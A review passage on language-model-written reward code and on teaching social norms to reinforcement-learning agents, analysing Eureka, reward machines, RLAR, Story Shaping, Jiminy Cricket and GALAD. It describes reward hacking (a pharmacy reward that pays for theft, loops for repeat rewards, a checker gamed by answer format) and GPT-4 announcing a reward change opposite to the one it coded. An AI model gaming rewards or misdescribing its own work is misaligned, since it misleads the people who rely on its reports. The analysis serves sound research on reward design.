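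In one run with the humanoid, the reward for speed rose from about 1 to over 200 while the reward for standing upright stayed at about 3.3. In response, GPT-4 rescaled both and added a penalty for wasted energy, and F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. On the nine tasks where Ma and colleagues tested a summary containing only F, the average score fell by 28.6%. F alone shows that a policy did badly but doesn't show which part of the reward to change.

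### A piece of Eureka's code

In another task, a robot hand turns an object to face a given direction, and F counts how many times in a row it succeeds. GPT-4's first reward function paid only for the right direction. After reading the summary, it decided to discourage spinning the object too fast. With shorter names, the second version is:

```python
direction = exp(-20 * error)            # 1 when the object faces the right way
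if spin > 5:                            # the object is turning fast
    penalty = exp(-10 * (spin - 5))     # meant to punish fast spinning
else:
    penalty = 0
total = direction - penalty
```

The penalty works backwards because it shrinks as the speed rises above the limit of 5. It is almost 1 just above the limit, but falls to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and to 0.00005 at a speed of 6. A hand that spins the object very fast therefore receives almost no penalty, even though the term is described in the accompanying explanation as a penalty for large speeds.

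F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each candidate had only one training run, so the increase may have been luck, or the narrow penalty may have helped in some other way. The search can't distinguish a reward that works for the stated reason from one that works by accident.

### Did Eureka beat the experts?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks from Isaac Gym, a simulator that can train many copies of a robot at once, and 20 came from Dexterity, a set of tasks for a pair of robot hands. Researchers had already written reward functions for both sets. The tasks appeared around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model probably hadn't seen many solutions.

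Ma and colleagues write in the abstract that Eureka outperformed human experts on 83% of the tasks. In the results, they write that it "exceeds or performs on par" with the experts on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract appears to include ties.

The average improvement of 52% also needs some explanation. For each task, the score is

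(Eureka − F alone) ÷ |expert − F alone|,

where each term is the success of a policy trained on that reward. An expert's reward normally scores 1. If training on F alone succeeds 10% of the time, the expert's reward 20% and Eureka's 50%, Eureka scores 4. A small difference between the expert and F alone can produce a huge score, and one of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet reached 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

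The upper limit stops a few tasks from dominating the average, while the lower one hides how much worse than F alone a reward did. Even with the limits, 52% isn't necessarily a typical gain. If Eureka reached the maximum on eight tasks and only matched the experts on the other 21, the average improvement would be 55%.

### Choosing and judging by the same measure

The search picked its reward functions by F, the same measure used in the comparison with the experts. The best of 16 candidates may just have had the luckiest training run, so Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on the final reward and averaged their results. They also kept training settings that suited the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

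But even in new training runs, Eureka keeps the advantage of having searched for a high F. It had up to 400 attempts per task, and the main results report the best of its five searches. The experts' functions came with the benchmark and went through no such search in this experiment. The results show that GPT-4, with many attempts and access to F, can find rewards that raise F more than an expert's published reward does, but not that its rewards are better in ways that F doesn't measure.

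This matters because some of the fitness functions are crude. In one Dexterity task, the hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but F checks only whether the spout is close to the bucket. Starting from the expert's reward, Eureka raised the success rate from 11% to 91%, but a run could count as a success without any water reaching the bucket.

The running humanoid was a more direct test of the gap between F and what people want. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments and had GPT-4 write one reward function per round. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps, the next waddled like a duck and the third hopped on one foot. Each time, the person described the problem in ordinary words and GPT-4 changed the reward.

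The researchers then showed videos of this humanoid and of the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward to 20 students who hadn't worked on the project. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran slightly slower and so scored lower on F. The comparison used only one pair of videos, but it shows that the search could maximise F and still miss what people cared about.

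Tayal and colleagues describe two later systems that changed the search. CARD improves reward code using recorded behaviour, without a new training run in every round, and PROF works from existing data.

### The pharmacy errand as code

Here is a made-up reward function that a language model might write for fetching medicine. After each action, the software calls the function and passes it the situation before and after that action.

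```python
def reward(before, after):
    total = 0
    if after.has_medicine and not before.has_medicine:
        total += 2                       # gets the medicine
    if after.at_home and after.has_medicine:
        total += 10                      # brings it home; the trip ends
    return total
```

The code runs without errors and looks reasonable, but it doesn't mention payment. One extra line, directly below `total = 0`, repairs that:

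```python
    if after.has_medicine and not after.paid: return 0
```

With γ = 0.9, and assuming the pharmacist hands over the medicine when the robot pays, the totals are:

| What the robot does | Original code | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Waits one turn, asks and pays | 8.02 | 8.02 |
| Waits eleven turns, asks and pays | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Jumps the queue, asks and pays | 8.91 | 8.91 |
| Steals | 9.90 | 0 |

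The new line is a condition, so nobody has to choose the size of a fine, and stealing earns nothing however long the queue is. But jumping the queue is still the best policy, because the function has no term for the queue. The repair also works only if the environment records whether the robot has paid. Eureka's prompt restricts GPT-4 to variables that the environment already provides, so Eureka can't find this repair if there is no record of payment.

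### What readable code makes possible

A shopkeeper could spot the missing payment if someone explained the function line by line. A programmer could then fix the code without collecting more stories or retraining a scorer. A neural network that gives theft a high score has no single line that a programmer could change to correct it.

People can also test the code before training an agent. The table above took a few lines of arithmetic, and a computer could run the same check on hundreds of recorded trips in seconds. If a recorded theft earns more than an honest purchase, the designer knows the reward is wrong. Xie and colleagues suggest that checking what the code means before training could reduce costs.

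Reading the explanation that comes with the code isn't enough, as the backwards penalty shows. There is another example in a task where two robot hands pass an object from one to the other. The expert's reward depended on both the object's position and its orientation:

expert's reward = exp(−10 × distance − 0.2 × rotation error).

The summary showed that the rotation error hardly changed during training. GPT-4 replied that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance part alone. The function it wrote works out as:

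new reward = exp(−12.5 × distance − 0.1 × rotation error).

The model halved the weight on rotation and increased the weight on distance, the opposite of what it had announced. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%. F for this task checks only the object's position, so neglecting rotation did not lower the success rate. An engineer could have caught the mistake by comparing the two formulas, but F and the explanation alone would have suggested that the change had worked as intended.

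Omissions are harder to spot than mistakes, because the reader has to think of a line that isn't there. Reward functions for real robots are also harder to read, since they may combine fingertip distances, rotations and exponentials. The pharmacy code is unusually easy to read because it uses words such as "paid".

### When the reward forgets the story so far

The pharmacy function takes only the situations just before and just after an action as input, so the reward can't depend on anything earlier. Suppose the reward for getting the medicine is 3 instead of 2. After paying, the robot could repeatedly put the medicine back on the counter and pick it up again. The environment still records that the robot has paid, so each pick-up earns another 3. Repeating this earns 11.5 in total, compared with 8.7 for going straight home.

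Quixote avoided such loops with its trajectory tree, which kept track of the agent's place in the story. A reward machine does the same with a small set of stages. Certain events move the agent from one stage to another, and the reward depends on which move it makes. A machine for the pharmacy could look like this:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Waits until it is served | Served | 1 |
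| Served | Pays for the medicine | Paid | 1 |
| Paid | Comes home with the medicine | Finished | 10 |
| Start or Served | Takes the medicine without paying | Failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and earns nothing. The robot can't collect the same reward twice, and only a robot that has waited and paid can earn the final 10. With a one-turn wait, the honest trip is worth 8.19. A robot that steals immediately gets 0, and one that waits and then steals gets 0.9. The honest trip is the best choice no matter how long the queue is, because every shortcut gives up the later rewards.

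As in Quixote, the agent needs to know the current stage as well as its surroundings. Quixote's tree is a reward machine whose branches never rejoin, so getting a prescription from the clinic and getting one from the doctor's office each need their own copy of the rest of the errand. In an ordinary reward machine, both could lead to the same stage, "has a prescription", and the rest of the errand would appear only once.

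*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to build these machines from a written description of the task and a picture of the environment. In one example, the agent collects keys and opens doors on the way to a final goal. Each stage also has a written description, which the software turns into a vector and gives to the agent. If two tasks both include a stage for finding a key, the descriptions will be similar, so the agent can reuse what it has learned.

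This replaces the dozens of stories behind a plot graph with a single task description. But a reward machine can react only to events the software detects. If the software labels picking up the medicine as paying, the machine moves to the wrong stage and rewards the agent for stealing, as a false match did in Quixote.

### Stages without a memory

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, also divide a task into stages, but work out the current stage from the present situation alone. A language model writes a list of short subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object", along with two functions. One identifies the current subtask, and the other, Φ, measures overall progress. The reward is

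γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state) + a bonus for success.

The first two terms are potential-based shaping, so the agent can't gain net reward by going in a loop. The agent also receives a description of its current subtask. The language model writes the list and both functions in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% on some long tasks, such as standing a peg upright, while the methods they compared against, including Text2Reward, stayed below 15%.

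Inferring the stage from the current state works well for many robot tasks, because a robot that is holding a peg must have grasped it. It works less well when the history matters. If the environment doesn't record payment, a robot that paid for medicine and one that didn't look the same as they leave the pharmacy, so both would be at the stage "return home".

Because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, this method can't stop the theft unless the designer includes payment in the test for success. A reward machine can change which behaviour is best, so it can discourage theft, but it lacks shaping's guarantee that a badly designed reward won't change the best policy for the original task.

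### Writing checks for other language models

Reward code can also train language models. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to build a library of reward tools for mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. For each question, the system checks whether the library has a suitable tool, and GPT-5 creates one if it doesn't.

For tasks with clear answers, GPT-5 plans up to five ways to check an answer and writes the best one as a Python program. A tool for mathematics might extract the final number and compare it with the correct answer, and a tool for programming might run the code on test cases. For tasks such as conversation, where no simple program can judge quality, GPT-5 searches the website Hugging Face for a suitable reward model and writes the code to use it. Before adding a tool to the library, the system tests each new program and compares the description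 of each downloaded model with its documentation.

Feng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The table shows their average scores across all tests. The last Qwen3 figure is calculated from the reported improvement of 61.9%.

| Reward used in training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One general reward model | 23.5 | 29.3 |
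| Rewards chosen by people for each task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| Marks from GPT-5 | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Using one general reward model for everything cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 60.5% to 11.3%, while RLAR raised it to 73.6%. In a separate test of choosing between answers, Feng and colleagues found that picking a reward model for each question gave the right choice 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model.

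RLAR's lead over marks from GPT-5 is less than two points for either model, and other results suggest such small differences may not mean much. The rewards chosen by people included an exact check of mathematical answers, yet training with them lowered Llama's accuracy on the school problems to 42.4%. The same rewards raised Qwen3's accuracy from 32% to 95.3%. A jump that large may mean the model mainly learned to write its answers in a form the checker could read, which may also partly explain RLAR's large improvement with Qwen3.

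## Did the aim of teaching social norms survive the change of method?

Research on reward code mostly measures task success, such as whether the drawer opens, the robot covers enough ground or the final answer is correct. The closest it came to judging conduct was Eureka's test of which way of running people preferred. Riedl and Harrison had hoped for an agent that would learn a culture's unspoken values from its stories. After Quixote, they and others kept working on this, mostly in text games, where the agent reads a description of its surroundings and types commands. Several later systems made agents behave better, but the most effective ones use the norm to steer the agent's choice of actions rather than including it in the reward function.

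### A classifier trained on a comic

*Goofus & Gallant* is a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always behaves badly, so the character's name labels the behaviour in each panel as good or bad. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Spencer Frazier, Md Sultan Al Nahian, Riedl and Harrison collected 1,387 sentences from the strips of 1995 to 2017 and replaced the two names with pronouns. They trained classifiers on half of the sentences to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The best one, built on BERT, labelled 90.8% of the other half correctly.

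Twenty people scored lower than the classifier, at 81.8%, but this doesn't mean that the classifier was better at judging social behaviour. The researchers had asked people whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, which is a slightly different question from the one the classifier answered. The classifier had also been trained on hundreds of examples of the comic's phrasing.

To be useful as a reward, the classifier has to work outside the comic. The researchers tested it on plot events from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for fiction writers, and on sentences from science-fiction plot summaries, both labeled by crowd workers. The best classifiers trained only on the comic scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on science fiction. The published precision and recall imply that about three quarters of the *Plotto* events had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would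 have scored just as well. The science-fiction result is better evidence, because always giving the same label would have scored only about 63% there.

With extra training on each new collection, the scores rose to 83.8% and 87.4%. Al Nahian and colleagues later quoted 83% and 85% as results without extra training, but the tables in the original preprint don't support that.

A follow-up by Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, reached 94.05% on the comic. A standard sentiment classifier, which detects whether a text sounds positive or negative, reached 62.5%, so the comic's labels don't simply separate positive sentences from negative ones. But when the researchers used only the 819 sentences with usable pictures, the best text classifier fell to 72.9%. The training set was only slightly smaller than in the original study,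 so its size alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

### Adding the norm to a task

In 2021, Al Nahian and colleagues used the comic classifier to guide agents in three text games. One is the superhero game, in which the violent way of stopping a robbery is shorter than the peaceful one. In another, a player getting ready for a match can help or annoy teammates. In the third, a post office clerk has to find and stamp forms. Each time the clerk helps someone, one form chosen at random stops earning a reward.

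The classifier gives every action two scores, A for acceptable and U for unacceptable. The researchers tried three ways of using them:

- They multiplied the task reward by A.
- They multiplied the task reward by A − U.
- They left the task reward alone and multiplied the agent's own preference for each action by A − U before it chose. This is called policy shaping, because it changes the agent's choices directly.

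In the superhero game, agents with either of the multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route. In the post office, they almost never helped anyone. The formulas suggest why, since helping a customer earns no task reward and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. Only policy shaping produced a helpful clerk. By the researchers' measure, it behaved well two to six times as often as the others, but it earned only about 40% of the highest task score. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much stamping a form matters compared with helping a customer, which the classifier has no information about.

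The policy-shaping formula, taken literally, can also make an approved action less likely, because the agent's preferences may be negative numbers. Multiplying a preference of −2 by an approving score of 3 lowers it to −6.

The wording of the actions mattered as well. Crowd workers had written three descriptions of each action for the classifier to read. With two of the three sets, the superhero strongly preferred peaceful actions, but with the remaining set it mixed peaceful and violent ones. The classifier's average scores show how weak its guidance was:

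| Action | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Persuade the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

By these averages, annoying teammates was nearly as acceptable as helping them, shooting the robbers was slightly better than talking them into surrendering, and walking south was worse than either. The classifier did separate beating the informant (0.333) from asking him politely (0.294), which may be why the superhero still tended to take the peaceful route. Quixote's automatic matching had a similar weakness.

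### One story instead of hundreds

Peng and colleagues went back to stories in 2023, but their method, Story Shaping, needs only one for each task. Software turns the story into a knowledge graph, a list of facts with three parts each. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, DRINK, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). Another graph records the agent's own world as it plays. The agent earns a bonus whenever a new fact in its own graph also appears in the story's graph. The reward at each step is

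r′ = r + α × ρ × n + β × e.

Here r is the game's own reward, n is the number of new facts that match the story, and ρ is the bonus for each match. The last term, e, rewards facts the agent has never come across, which encourages it to explore. The weights α and β set how much the two bonuses count.

The story's graph leaves out the order of events, so the agent has to learn the required order by trial and error. If the story mentions coffee and the game has none, the agent misses one bonus and continues. The graph avoids Quixote's enormous trees and its need for many stories. It also drops Quixote's penalty for everything outside the story.

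In the pharmacy errand, with a penalty of 1 per action instead of discounting, theft is worth 7 and the purchase 5. If the story mentions waiting in line and paying, the honest robot collects two bonuses that the thief misses. Buying then scores higher than stealing only if each bonus is worth more than 1, or more than 6 with the eleven-turn wait. Story Shaping derives what to reward from a single story, but someone still has to choose the amounts.

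Peng and colleagues tested the method on three games about everyday life. In *9:05*, a man wakes up and has to get to work. He can leave immediately and win, but the story given to the agent also has him eat a Pop-Tart and take a shower. People read a record of one game played with the story and one played without it, and said which showed more common sense and knowledge of social norms.

| Game | Steps with story | Steps without | Preferred with story | Preferred without | No preference |
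|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 16.30 | 7.25 | 63.6% | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Shopping | 12.35 | 6.30 | 66.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| Seeing a doctor | 19.15 | 14.30 | 53.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

Both agents won every test of *9:05* and the shopping game, and 95% of the tests of the doctor game. The extra steps were therefore mostly detours, such as taking a shower or trying on the clothes, and didn't stop the agent from winning.

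The samples were tiny, though. The study had 30 participants, and the percentages for *9:05* fit 11 judgements, with 7 for the agent with the story, 1 for the agent without it and 3 ties. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would occur about 7% of the time by an exact sign test. Peng and colleagues report a significant result for *9:05* from a different test. They found no significant preference in the doctor game.

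They also report an automatic "commonsense score", which in *9:05* was 3.90 with the story and 0.40 without it. The main text defines this score as the bonus that the agent trained on, but the appendix describes it as points for taking a shower and eating the Pop-Tart, the two acts named in the story. Under either definition, a high score shows only that the agent did what it was rewarded for. Quixote's consistency test had the same flaw.

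ChatGPT could also write the stories when given a game's opening description and asked what the player would do before reaching the goal. With these stories, people preferred the agent by 71.4% to 14.3% in *9:05* and by 62.5% to 25.0% in the shopping game. One shopping story mentioned a directory of stores that the game didn't contain, but agents still completed every test game. This is progress on the cost of collecting stories, although only 34 people took part.

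### A story about a thief

Peng and colleagues also wrote stories for four characters in a fantasy game. The adventurer arms himself and looks for treasure, and the lazy bum does as little as possible. The thief takes gold from a manor house and a sermon hall. The thug kills a watchmaker who had cheated him. People saw two agents, one trained on a given character's story and the other on a different story, and had to say which was which. Between 58% and 73% chose correctly, depending on the character, and every agent finished the game.

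This is a success for a game designer but a warning for anyone hoping that stories will teach good values. The method gives a bonus for matching the story, whatever the story describes, so it taught theft and killing just as well as it taught an everyday activity like breakfast.

ChatGPT wouldn't write the thug's story because of its restrictions on violence. It wrote one for the thief and advised him to avoid places where stealing might have consequences. But the published results include a thug with a ChatGPT story. This may be a mislabelled result for the lazy bum, whose story ChatGPT did write.

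### Moral labels in text adventures

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built a much larger test from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally relevant action. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where theft is a 2 and murder is a 3. In expert walkthroughs of these games, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral, and one game rewards the player for gruesomely killing a lizard.

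In the main experiment, the agents trained on flags from a language model rather than on these labels. The model, which had been trained on everyday moral judgements, scored each action as a short sentence starting with "I" and flagged it if the score passed a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a fine, which took 0.5 off the reward for a flagged action, with a near-ban, which took 10 off the agent's estimate of the action's value, so the agent hardly ever chose it. They also tested both penalties with the students' labels in place of the language model, as a perfect judge.

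| Agent | Immorality | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Fine, from the language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, from the language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Fine, from the perfect judge | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, from the perfect judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Immorality is the total seriousness of the harm done to others in one episode. The ban reduced it by 39% with almost no loss of points. Hendrycks and colleagues also report a 64% reduction, which is roughly the result of dividing the difference by the score with the ban instead of the score without it.

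The ban beat the penalty with both judges, but the penalty was only half a point, and a larger one might have done better. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a penalty has a basic advantage because it can depend on what the action led to, while a ban has to be decided beforehand.

They conclude that agents can behave better without doing worse at the game. That holds only for the part of the games the agents reached, where they earned less than 4% of the available points. The expert walkthroughs avoid most unnecessary harm and still have an immorality score of 14.12, so the later parts of these games probably require some bad behaviour. A more capable agent would eventually have to choose between earning points and behaving well.

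### Filtering the options

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) moved the norm even further from the reward by applying it before the agent starts learning the game. Their agent, GALAD, picks from a short list of actions proposed by a small language model. While the small model learns from records of other games, Delphi, a model about 100 times larger, estimates how likely each recorded action is to be bad. An action with a 90% chance of being bad counts for only a tenth as much in this training as one with no chance of being bad, so the small model rarely learns to suggest it.

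On the Jiminy Cricket games, scored without the seriousness levels, GALAD's harm score was 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the ban. GALAD earned 3.76% of the points, compared with 3.39% for the ban. Ammanabrolu and colleagues report 25% less harm, but they divide harm by progress through the game. The harm score itself was 15% lower.

They then added a penalty for bad actions to GALAD's reward, but harm rose to 1.53 and the share of points fell to 2.45%. They think training on a task and a norm at once is difficult, and that an agent learns more easily if it already knows what not to do. The model that set the penalty was smaller than the one that had trained the filter, which may account for part of the difference.

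Behaving badly didn't reliably earn more points either. A version of GALAD trained to prefer bad actions earned 3.49% of the points, less than the ordinary version.

The trade-off is easier to see in MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Pan and others based on professionally written interactive fiction. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), its test set has 30 games, with labels for power-seeking, disutility (harm to wellbeing) and thirteen kinds of ethical violation. Power-seeking includes gains in money and influence. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a method for supervising agents cut violations in one game from 30.0% to 8.2%, while the agent kept 76% of the reward it had earned without supervision. The method used the benchmark's own labels to choose a safe fallback action, so the test was not fully independent.

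### Whose norms does the reward carry?

Riedl said that Quixote's values came from the people the researchers chose as storytellers. In the later systems, more people shape the norms. The comic classifier learned what an American publisher wanted to teach children, and the researchers left out strips from before 1995 because social conventions had changed, a sensible decision that was also a choice about values.

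Delphi learned from five collections of moral judgements. In 2025, Al Nahian and colleagues warned that it might give biased judgements because its material came from online forums such as Reddit. When ChatGPT wrote the stories for Story Shaping, OpenAI's rules let an agent learn from a thief but not from a thug, though the people who wrote the prompt had decided to include a thief.

People also disagree about the labels. For *Learning Norms from Stories*, five crowd workers judged each of 800 science-fiction events, and the researchers kept only the 445 on which all five agreed, so the classifier's accuracy figures cover only the clear cases. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowd workers scenes from the Jiminy Cricket games, the workers agreed with the students on whether an act was good or bad 67% of the time, but on the whole label, including who was affected and how seriously,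 only 24% of the time.

For the 2025 version of the comic collection, the researchers asked crowd workers to choose which of 27 principles each panel upheld or violated. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose two principles per panel. In a check of 100 panels, reviewers accepted at least one of the two 93% of the time and both 61% of the time. GPT-4o made the labels more consistent but did not resolve the disagreement between people, since it is easier to accept a suggested principle than to choose the same one independently.

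These figures probably understate the differences between cultures. The workers who chose the principles all came from English-speaking countries, and those who labelled the *Plotto* events lived in the United States. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's training data, the games and the labels lean heavily towards Western norms. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the moral judgements used to train their own language model as having high cross-cultural agreement, which is more plausible for judgements about murder than for those about queueing and politeness.

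Current language models understand sentences much better than the classifiers of 2019 to 2022, so they should rarely confuse helping teammates with annoying them. But even if a model understood every sentence perfectly, someone would still have to decide whose judgement it should match.

### Are stories a good source of values?

The best argument for stories is that they can show people what not to do. Someone demonstrating a task to a robot can't easily demonstrate not stealing, whereas a story can include a theft and make clear that it was wrong. *Learning Norms from Stories* adds that protagonists often display the virtues a culture admires, while villains break its rules. Fables and children's books exist partly to teach these norms.

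A program that learns from stories has to identify which character to imitate, and few stories make this as easy as *Goofus & Gallant*, in which one boy is always right and the other is always wrong. *Plotto* contained openly racist and misogynistic plot events, and removing them cut the collection from 1,462 events to 900. The Infocom games, which are also stories, reward players for theft and cruelty because that makes a good adventure. Even a perfectly labelled collection is easy to misuse, since anyone can swap the labels and train an agent to behave badly.

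In 2025, Al Nahian and colleagues argued for using small, carefully chosen collections of children's stories instead of huge collections from the internet. The small collections have cleaner labels but far fewer of them. One monthly comic yielded only 1,387 sentences in more than twenty years. The labels also mark acts only as good or bad. A classifier trained on them gets no direct information about whether jumping a queue is worse than lying, so it can't determine how large each penalty should be.

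Stories also show conduct in context, but most of these systems discard much of that context when they turn text into a training signal. The comic classifier processes one sentence at a time, Hendrycks and colleagues' language model processes a single command, and Story Shaping ignores the order of events. GALAD keeps slightly more context because Delphi evaluates each action together with the last two descriptions of the scene.

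One sentence that was hard for the 2025 classifier was "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". It combines a bad act, breaking the camera, with a good one, owning up. It also leaves out whether the boy had been careless or just unlucky, which a longer story could have included.

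## What human work and computing do the newer rewards still need?

Quixote needed a collection of stories for every new situation, and someone had to connect them to the agent's world. Later methods need much less writing for each task, but most of them need large sets of labels, hundreds of training runs or a simulator whose source code a language model can read.

The table compares five systems. Its counts cover a single use of each method and leave out the extra runs researchers did to check their results.

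| | Quixote | LEARN | GPT-3 as scorer | Motif | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from people | 60 stories for Robbery World, a hand-made plot graph for Pharmacy World | 6,870 descriptions of game clips, plus an instruction per task | An aim, as a phrase or a few examples | A prompt describing good play | A task description |
| Labelled data | None | 160,000 training pairs, which software made from the descriptions | Up to 10 examples | 500,000 pairs with labels from Llama 2 | None |
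| Matching by hand | Every event in Pharmacy World | None | A program that turns episodes into text | None, because NetHack supplies messages | None |
| Environment's code | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, or an equivalent list of variables |
| Language-model calls | None | None | One per episode | 500,000, before the new agent trains | Up to 400 (arithmetic) |
| Agents to train | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, including the one that made the recordings | Up to 400 (arithmetic) |
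| Needed for a new task | Stories, matching and reward amounts | An instruction, or a new data set for another game | An aim, plus a new program for another environment | New labels, plus new recordings for another game | A description, a fitness function and a new search |

### Eureka's 400 candidates

For each environment, Ma and colleagues allowed for

5 searches × 5 rounds × 16 candidates = 400 reward functions (arithmetic).

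This is an upper limit on the number of training runs, since some programs crash before training starts. A single search has 80 candidates.

Writing rewards by hand also takes repeated training runs. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error. The benchmarks contain only the experts' final reward functions, so comparing them with Eureka's 400 functions leaves out the experts' earlier attempts.

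The search is practical because Isaac Gym runs on graphics processors, which can make learning up to a thousand times faster, according to Ma and colleagues. Because the candidates in a round don't depend on each other, all five searches could train their candidates for the same round together, 80 at a time, with enough processors. The whole job would then take about as long as five training runs in a row.

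A laboratory with physical robots would need 80 identical machines to do the same. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid for 10 million steps on each candidate reward. At an assumed 50 steps per second, a physical robot would need about 2.3 days for one candidate and 93 days for the 40 candidates in a search. These figures exclude time for repairs, even though an untrained humanoid falls often.

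Slow software causes the same difficulty. The NetHack agents in the ONI experiments each trained for 2 billion steps, so training 400 candidates for that many steps each would take 800 billion steps.

A laboratory can instead run the search in simulation and move the finished policy to a robot, as DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up to Eureka, did. But then someone has to build a simulator realistic enough for the policy to work on the robot too.

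### Model calls or training runs

Eureka needs at most 400 programs from GPT-4 and no model calls during training.

Scoring each step with a language model would be far slower. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this computationally prohibitive, as it would have been for ONI. The paper includes the GPT-3 scorer in this criticism, although that scorer gave only one judgment per episode.

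Motif needs its 500,000 comparisons only once. That is 1,250 for each of Eureka's 400 programs (500,000 ÷ 400), but Motif needed only two agents.

Which method needs less work and computing therefore depends on the environment. If training takes minutes, searching through hundreds of programs is practical. If it takes weeks, labelling once is more practical, provided that the environment produces descriptions worth labelling, as NetHack does. For a robot that records only joint angles, someone would first have to write a program that describes its movements in words.

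### Variables that somebody else chose

In Eureka, GPT-4 uses the source code to match words to the agent's world, so nobody has to do it by hand. From a name such as `fingertip_pos`, it can infer that the variable holds the positions of the fingertips. Ma and colleagues use a script to extract the code that defines these variables. They note that without source code, an API (an interface through which programs request data) could supply the same information.

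Whoever programmed the simulator has therefore already done a valuable part of the matching by deciding what to record and naming it clearly. When Ma and colleagues started the search from an expert's reward function, the result beat both the expert's function and ordinary Eureka on every task they selected, even where the expert's function was poor. They suggest that human designers generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

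The code doesn't always contain enough information. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, on a cabinet-opening task. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards had the drawer open for an average of 7% of the steps, compared with 36% for those trained on the simulator's own reward, although the 36% result varied widely between training runs. They blame a gap between the task description and what the source code revealed. Eureka had done very well on a cabinet task in its original experiments, so the smaller model or the newer simulator may also have contributed.

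Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt (unrelated to LEARN), which reads a description in ordinary language instead of code. But someone has to write that description. For their experiments, they adapted existing documentation and added information from the simulator's source code, so a person still had to read the code.

### Who decides what counts as success?

Cardenoso and Caarls mainly object that Eureka can't define good performance by itself, so someone has to provide a fitness function for every task.

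A fitness function is usually easier to write than a reward, because it only has to rank finished policies, not guide an untrained agent. For the pharmacy errand, it could be 1 if the robot waits its turn, pays and brings the medicine home, and 0 otherwise. But the person writing it still has to remember to include waiting and paying.

Ma and colleagues accept that a fitness function may be missing or may not match what people want. In that case, they propose having a person write comments, as with the running humanoid. That experiment had only one candidate per round, and watching 16 candidates per round would be much more work.

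LEARN-Opt also uses language models to write the measure. One model works out what the task requires and proposes a metric. Another turns the metric into code and writes a rule for ranking the candidates. The system builds three such evaluators, which vote on the best candidate in each round. In one test task, a four-legged robot called the Ant had to run forward as fast as possible. The table gives its average speed in new training runs.

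| Source of the reward | Average of 10 searches | Best of 10 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward (no search) | 7.04 | 7.04 |
| Eureka | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| LEARN-Opt | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| LEARN-Opt with a metric from people | 7.01 | 7.49 |

The best searches beat the simulator's own reward, but the average search by Eureka or LEARN-Opt did worse than that reward, on this task and the other four. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users need to run the search several times. Ten searches, each with five rounds of eight candidates, again produce 400 reward functions (10 × 5 × 8).

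However, they used metrics they had written themselves to identify the best of the ten. A user without such a metric would need another way to choose, and picking at random gives the average result. On the Ant task, a human metric also raised that average from 5.30 to 7.01. LEARN-Opt can run without a fitness function, but these results don't show that its users can do without one.

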